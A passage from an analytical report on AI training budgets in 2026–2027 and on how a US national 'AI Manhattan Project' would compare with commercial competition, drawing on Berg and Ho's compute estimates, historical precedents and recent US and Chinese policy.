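The markets had only partly recovered by early December. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their listing price on 3 December, according to Hindustan Times, although Dina, citing the *Financial Times* on 2 December, put the company's value slightly below its value at listing. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's flat sales, Nvidia fell by about 8% and CoreWeave by 11%. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cautions that slower growth at one large customer doesn't prove that demand for AI has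 collapsed.

The companies' own plans changed less than their share prices. Nvidia raised its revenue outlook for 2027, and Amazon kept its plan to spend more that year. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Wall Street analysts cut their forecasts of AI spending while companies that rent out chips reported years-long customer backlogs. Both the lower forecasts and the backlogs can be right, since customers may want more capacity than lenders will finance.

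### Whether budgets will level off

The main argument that budgets will level off is that further increases would be hard to fund. The richest companies already spend all the cash their businesses generate, or more, so they need outside money to keep increasing their budgets, and that money has become more expensive. OpenAI is the clearest case, with about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade, no credit rating and flat recent sales. If its revenue stays near $50 billion in 2027, the shortfall against its forecast will be larger than the cash it expects to burn that year.

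Shareholders may also prefer slower development. Világgazdaság argues that a slower pace could let Anthropic earn more from its existing models, which is plausible if its rivals slow down too. Governments could also force a slowdown. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training of models that pose unacceptable risks.

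Demand for computing power still exceeded supply in October 2026. Amazon's cloud customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of future services, up from $496 billion three months earlier. Some of those customers are AI developers that rely on investors, so the figure doesn't only reflect demand from the wider economy. Developers also have cash to spend. Anthropic has roughly $250 billion from its reserves and share sale, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough to last about three years if it burns cash at the rate it expects for 2027.

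A fall in share prices could even prolong the growth by stopping weak projects before they absorb too much money. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who calls the constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". That may be true for investors, but a longer boom with slower growth could still produce smaller training budgets in 2030.

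Training budgets seem unlikely to level off in 2027, given the contracts developers have already signed and the money they hold. Slower growth is much more likely, and OpenAI's own plan assumes it. By mid-2028, several observations should show how much growth has slowed.

| Observation | If budgets are levelling off | If they are still growing fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware behind the largest run | Below $30 billion | $50 billion or more |
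| Largest documented final run | About $1.4 billion or less | $4 billion to $7 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Close to $50 billion | About $105 billion |
| Capex plans of Amazon and Alphabet for 2028 | No higher than in 2027 | Well above 2027 |
| New compute contracts | Shorter, with easier exits | Large minimum payments into the 2030s |

The $50 billion in the first row comes from extending the supercomputer trend to June 2028, and the $30 billion is the upper limit in Epoch AI's conservative scenario. The hardware should be easier to check than the cost of a training run, because the usual error in a cost estimate is large enough to make a slowdown look like rapid growth.

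Spending on final training runs could also keep rising after total budgets stop growing. A developer that raised the share of research compute it spends on final runs from OpenAI's 10% to MiniMax's 23% could spend more than twice as much on a run without increasing its research budget. That would sustain the earlier 2.4-fold annual growth for about a year, but leave less compute for experiments.

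## How a national project would differ

A government does not have to earn back what it spends on training, so it could keep spending after private investors would have stopped. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run a national project could carry out.

In a scenario Berg and Ho published through Epoch AI, the US government starts a national project and pools private AI resources, including computing power. Total investment in computing reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict such a project. They assume funding and political support and ask what the supply of chips and electricity would allow.

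### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

Published estimates of spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme range from 0.4% to nearly 1% of GDP, mostly because writers count different things. The most careful comparison is the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

| Share of GDP | What it counts | Who uses it |
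|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 0.4% | Spending in the peak year | Congressional Research Service, Berg and Ho |
| Manhattan Project, nearly 1% | Three years of spending, divided by one year's GDP | Carey |
| Apollo, 0.4% | Apollo alone in the peak year, $3.0 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| Apollo, about 0.5% | All of NASA in the same year, $4.5 billion | Carey |
| Apollo, 0.8% | All of NASA, from a higher count of its spending | Berg and Ho |

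The peak-year share is the right measure for a yearly budget, and it was 0.4% of GDP for both programmes. Carey's government ceiling of 1% of GDP was therefore about two and a half times either programme's peak-year share. The 0.8% figure is harder to explain because, with GDP at $815 billion in 1966, it implies that NASA spent about $6.5 billion, or $2 billion more than in the other two sources.

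Berg and Ho use 0.8% of GDP, which was about $244 billion in 2025. A project on the scale of Apollo alone, without the rest of NASA, would have 0.4%, or about $122 billion.

Adjusting for inflation rather than by share of GDP gives much smaller sums, because the economy has grown so much since the 1940s that the same share of GDP now buys far more. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's money, less than OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. An AI project with $122 billion a year would spend over three times that total annually.

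### From $244 billion a year to one training run

Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at $244 billion, with 80% going to hardware. In mid-2025, a dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of computing speed, and they expect that to improve by 30% a year. The hardware bought over three years would then have a combined peak speed of

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times 2.44 \times 10^{11} \times 2.2 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

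Running it for 100 days at 40% utilization, with simpler arithmetic that doubles the speed, gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also estimate the size of the run from Nvidia's sales. The AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and on current trends, companies there would buy another $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the total would be equivalent to 27 million H100s. They calculate that these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the 40% utilization used in the first method, the figure is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's run and 400 times Grok 4's.

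They don't estimate the cost of the run itself. Three years of purchases would provide about $590 billion of hardware. By Cottier and colleagues' depreciation method, a 100-day run at the end of 2027 would use up about $40 billion of the hardware's value, and energy would add to the cost. If the cost of commercial runs kept growing at the rate seen up to 2023, it would not reach that level until July 2030.

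Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. This may be too low. An H100 server with eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Berg and Ho get the lower figure by assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year and run at 40% utilization. Chips that are waiting for data still draw a lot of power, so if Berg and Ho reduced power in proportion to utilization, their estimate is too low. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated 6 gigawatts for a run of this size by assuming it would last three times as long as Llama 3.1-405B's. Without that assumption, the same method gives about 18 gigawatts.

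Supplying 7.4 gigawatts looks achievable. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho estimate that generators for the project would cost only about $8 billion. The government could also expand a site that companies were already building, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and take electricity from nearby plants, which would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. If the run needed 18 gigawatts, a single site would be much harder to supply, and the project would probably have to spread the run across several sites.

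### Weaknesses of the estimate

Berg and Ho name several problems themselves. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start a national project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. The project's demand would raise chip prices, which their calculation ignores. Such a large increase in scale would also require time for experiments and trial runs, however much money is available. GPT-4.5, a much smaller step, took longer and needed far more human work than OpenAI expected.

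The need for experiments is probably the most serious of these problems. Final runs use only a small part of developers' research compute, whereas the 2 × 10²⁹ estimate is for a single 100-day run on every chip. The project would have to do the preparatory research before that run, on a smaller stock of chips. The schedule is also tight, because a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to begin by mid-September. A project launched in July 2025 would have had just over two years to buy and install everything.

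No such project started in 2025 or 2026. The chips it would need may exist by the end of 2027 anyway, because companies are buying them. Google, Meta and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 8 million H100s at the end of 2025. If their combined stock grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean expects worldwide, it will pass 27 million around the middle of 2027. But a government could use those chips only by taking them from customers and researchers, or by paying their owners to do so.

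### Pooling matters more than money

Private spending has already overtaken the yearly budget Berg and Ho assume for a national project. Williams (2025) found in *16 charts that explain the AI boom* that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle spent $241 billion on capex in 2024, or 0.82% of US GDP. By the second quarter of 2025, their capex had risen to 1.28% of GDP. For 2026, Amazon and Alphabet alone planned capex of at least $415 billion, 70% more than the project's yearly budget.

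Not all of this money buys AI hardware, and Williams estimates that only 70% to 75% of it stays in the United States. In a narrower forecast reported by TechRadar, the investment firm Bridgewater says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Even if only 70% of that went to American sites, the total would be $455 billion, nearly twice $244 billion.

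A government could match Apollo's share of GDP and still spend less than AI companies already do. But it could also control how those companies use their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the chips would increase the computing power behind the largest US project by a factor of four to five, even if the share going to its largest training run stayed the same. The largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would bring progress forward by about a year.

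If the largest commercial training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027, roughly a tenth of the project's run. Pooling chips accounts for a factor of four to five of that difference, and the remaining factor of about two has to come from using a larger share of the pooled chips for the project's run.

At their sales levels of autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $32 billion every 100 days. A national project that used all their chips would stop most of that revenue, a cost the yearly budget leaves out, and their customers would lose the service. The project could leave some of the chips for customers, but its training run would then be smaller.

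### The two paths compared

| | Commercial competition | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Revenue and a lead over rivals | A capability the government wants first |
| Source of money | Customers, investors, lenders, suppliers | Taxes and public borrowing |
| Spending ceiling | What investors expect to earn back | What Congress will approve; the precedents peaked at 0.4% of GDP |
| Duplicated work | Rivals repeat one another's experiments | Less, though a project may try several methods at once |
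| Power over chips and electricity | Contracts, prices and permits | Priority orders and possibly requisition |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, but public accounts for listed companies | Classification, possibly of the budget too |
| When AI profits fall | Funding becomes scarce and budgets shrink | Little direct effect, but lower tax revenue and political support could matter |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had clear aims, and everyone could tell when they had succeeded. Success would be hard to define for an AI project. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the two programmes with US energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which had several conflicting goals and needed private buyers for its results. Spending on energy research never exceeded 0.1% of GDP. AI resembles energy research in that private customers already buy most of what the industry makes, whereas the government was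 the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing.

The government's legal powers could strongly affect who gets scarce equipment. Berg and Ho suggest the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders ahead of everyone else's, and they believe the act would also let it requisition power supplies. The Manhattan Project's orders had similar priority. These powers can move chips between American buyers, but they can't make foreign factories produce more, and TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan.

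Secrecy would also make spending much harder to forecast. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. The project was originally estimated to cost $148 million up to 1944, and it eventually cost $2.2 billion. A secret AI project would not publish a prospectus, but outsiders would probably notice a site that drew more power than New York City.

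Public funding rose quickly and then fell quickly in all three programmes that the Congressional Research Service compares. Energy research lost much of its support in the 1980s, after oil prices fell. Falling AI profits wouldn't directly stop a national project, but the project could lose its funding once it had met its goal or the threat seemed to have passed.

### What governments have done so far

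In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every area of thought. The proposal came first among the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for AI equipment to receive a "DX Rating", the highest priority for defence orders.

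The commission's proposal comes closest to a national project, but it named no sum and didn't call for pooling the companies' chips. Congress has not set up such a programme. Government contracts might even reinforce the commercial path, because a developer with guaranteed public revenue can borrow more. Two commissioners defended the idea of a national project in an interview with Axios (2025), and by November 2026 they were the commission's chair and vice chair. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission's annual report that year focused on AI, chips and data security and made 30 recommendations.

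The White House launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the programme aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. These commitments total about 3% of the yearly sum in Berg and Ho's scenario.

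Little of this money goes to training frontier models. The first year's awards cover 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the larger ones share $159 million, about a third of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. These twelve include work on fusion, rare-earth metals and chip design, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Companies provide some computing power for scientists to share through Genesis but keep control of the rest.

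Congress has also been reluctant to pay. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November 2026 capped Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He has denied reports that his office diverts money from other research to fund the mission.

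The White House took several more steps in autumn 2026, but none of them funds or pools training:

- **Executive Order 14434 (29 September)** tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), though it also started work on a new legal definition.
- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, from the same day, is a voluntary agreement in which six companies promise internal controls, risk reviews and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the government's approach as light regulation.
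- **The Super Intelligence Force (4 October)** coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. Its reported charter includes the question of whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the defence secretary, could recommend a larger role for the government. But its early work is about safety. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

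China's government funds AI developers. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that "state policy and capital" support the Chinese strategy of releasing models that anyone can download. State capital can raise a company's training budget, but it doesn't by itself combine the chips of several companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, have trained their models separately.

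Pooling chips might matter more to China than to the United States, because China can't freely buy more of the best ones. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes China's shortage of computing power mainly to US export controls. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and the US Commerce Department has issued a rule to stop this. A Chinese national project would therefore gain more from combining its companies' existing chips in one training run than from extra money.

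### Whether a national project would speed up spending

Supporters of a national project argue that a government can commit money for years and order suppliers to put the project first. Berg and Ho calculate that a national project could bring the largest training run forward by about two years. But the director of Genesis spent much of 2026 asking Congress for less than Anthropic pays for computing in two weeks. Public money may well arrive more slowly than private money unless a military crisis speeds it up, as the attack on Pearl Harbor did for the atomic bomb.

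A national project could also reduce total spending while making the largest training run bigger. If the government took over developers' chips without compensating them for lost sales, the developers' revenue would fall, and lenders would be less willing to finance new data centres. If it compensated them generously and didn't disrupt service to their customers, private investment might continue or even grow, but the government would get fewer chips for its own run. Berg and Ho avoid this trade-off by assuming that enough investment will be available.

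### Whether it would replace a wasteful race

A single project could avoid much of the spending that competing companies duplicate. It wouldn't need several teams to make the same discovery, and it could share each experiment's results with everyone working on the next one.

Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which method will work. The Manhattan Project made two bomb fuels, uranium and plutonium, at separate sites because its leaders weren't sure they could produce enough of either. An AI project would face the same uncertainty about training methods. A national project that used nearly all its chips for one training run could repeat Grok 4's disappointing result at 80 times the cost, and there would be no competing models to show that the result was disappointing.

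The race might also move from companies to countries. In the Tullock contest, the largest single budget occurs when there are two equal rivals, as there would be if the United States and China each ran one project and valued winning equally. Both might value winning far more than any company does, because military power would be at stake. The largest training budget could therefore rise even though competition among companies would end.

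### Whether it would provoke a rival

The Obsolete Newsletter criticised the USCC's recommendation on the day it came out, describing it as a call for a militarised race based on "threadbare evidence". China could treat an American project as a threat and start its own, even if it had not planned one. The United States would then cite the Chinese project as a reason to spend more.

This argument has some historical support. The United States created NASA in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and Congress agreed to fund Apollo only after the Soviet Union had sent the first human into space. In both cases, the government spent money it had not planned to spend because a rival had publicly succeeded. Fear of a rival can have the same effect when the threat is uncertain. In 1939, American scientists called for faster atomic research because they worried that Germany might be building a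 bomb.

Defenders of the USCC's proposal can reply that the race has already begun, so American restraint might change little in China. China was already supporting its AI industry, and the House committee regards the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate national strategy. But a crash programme to build one very powerful system would go much further than general support for an industry, and an American announcement could still persuade Chinese leaders to start one.

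Export controls limit how far China could match a larger American training run, at least while China lacks advanced chips. China might respond in other ways, such as stealing a finished model or pressuring Taiwan. Pressure on Taiwan could also raise the cost of the American project or stop it, because most of the chips the project would need come from there.
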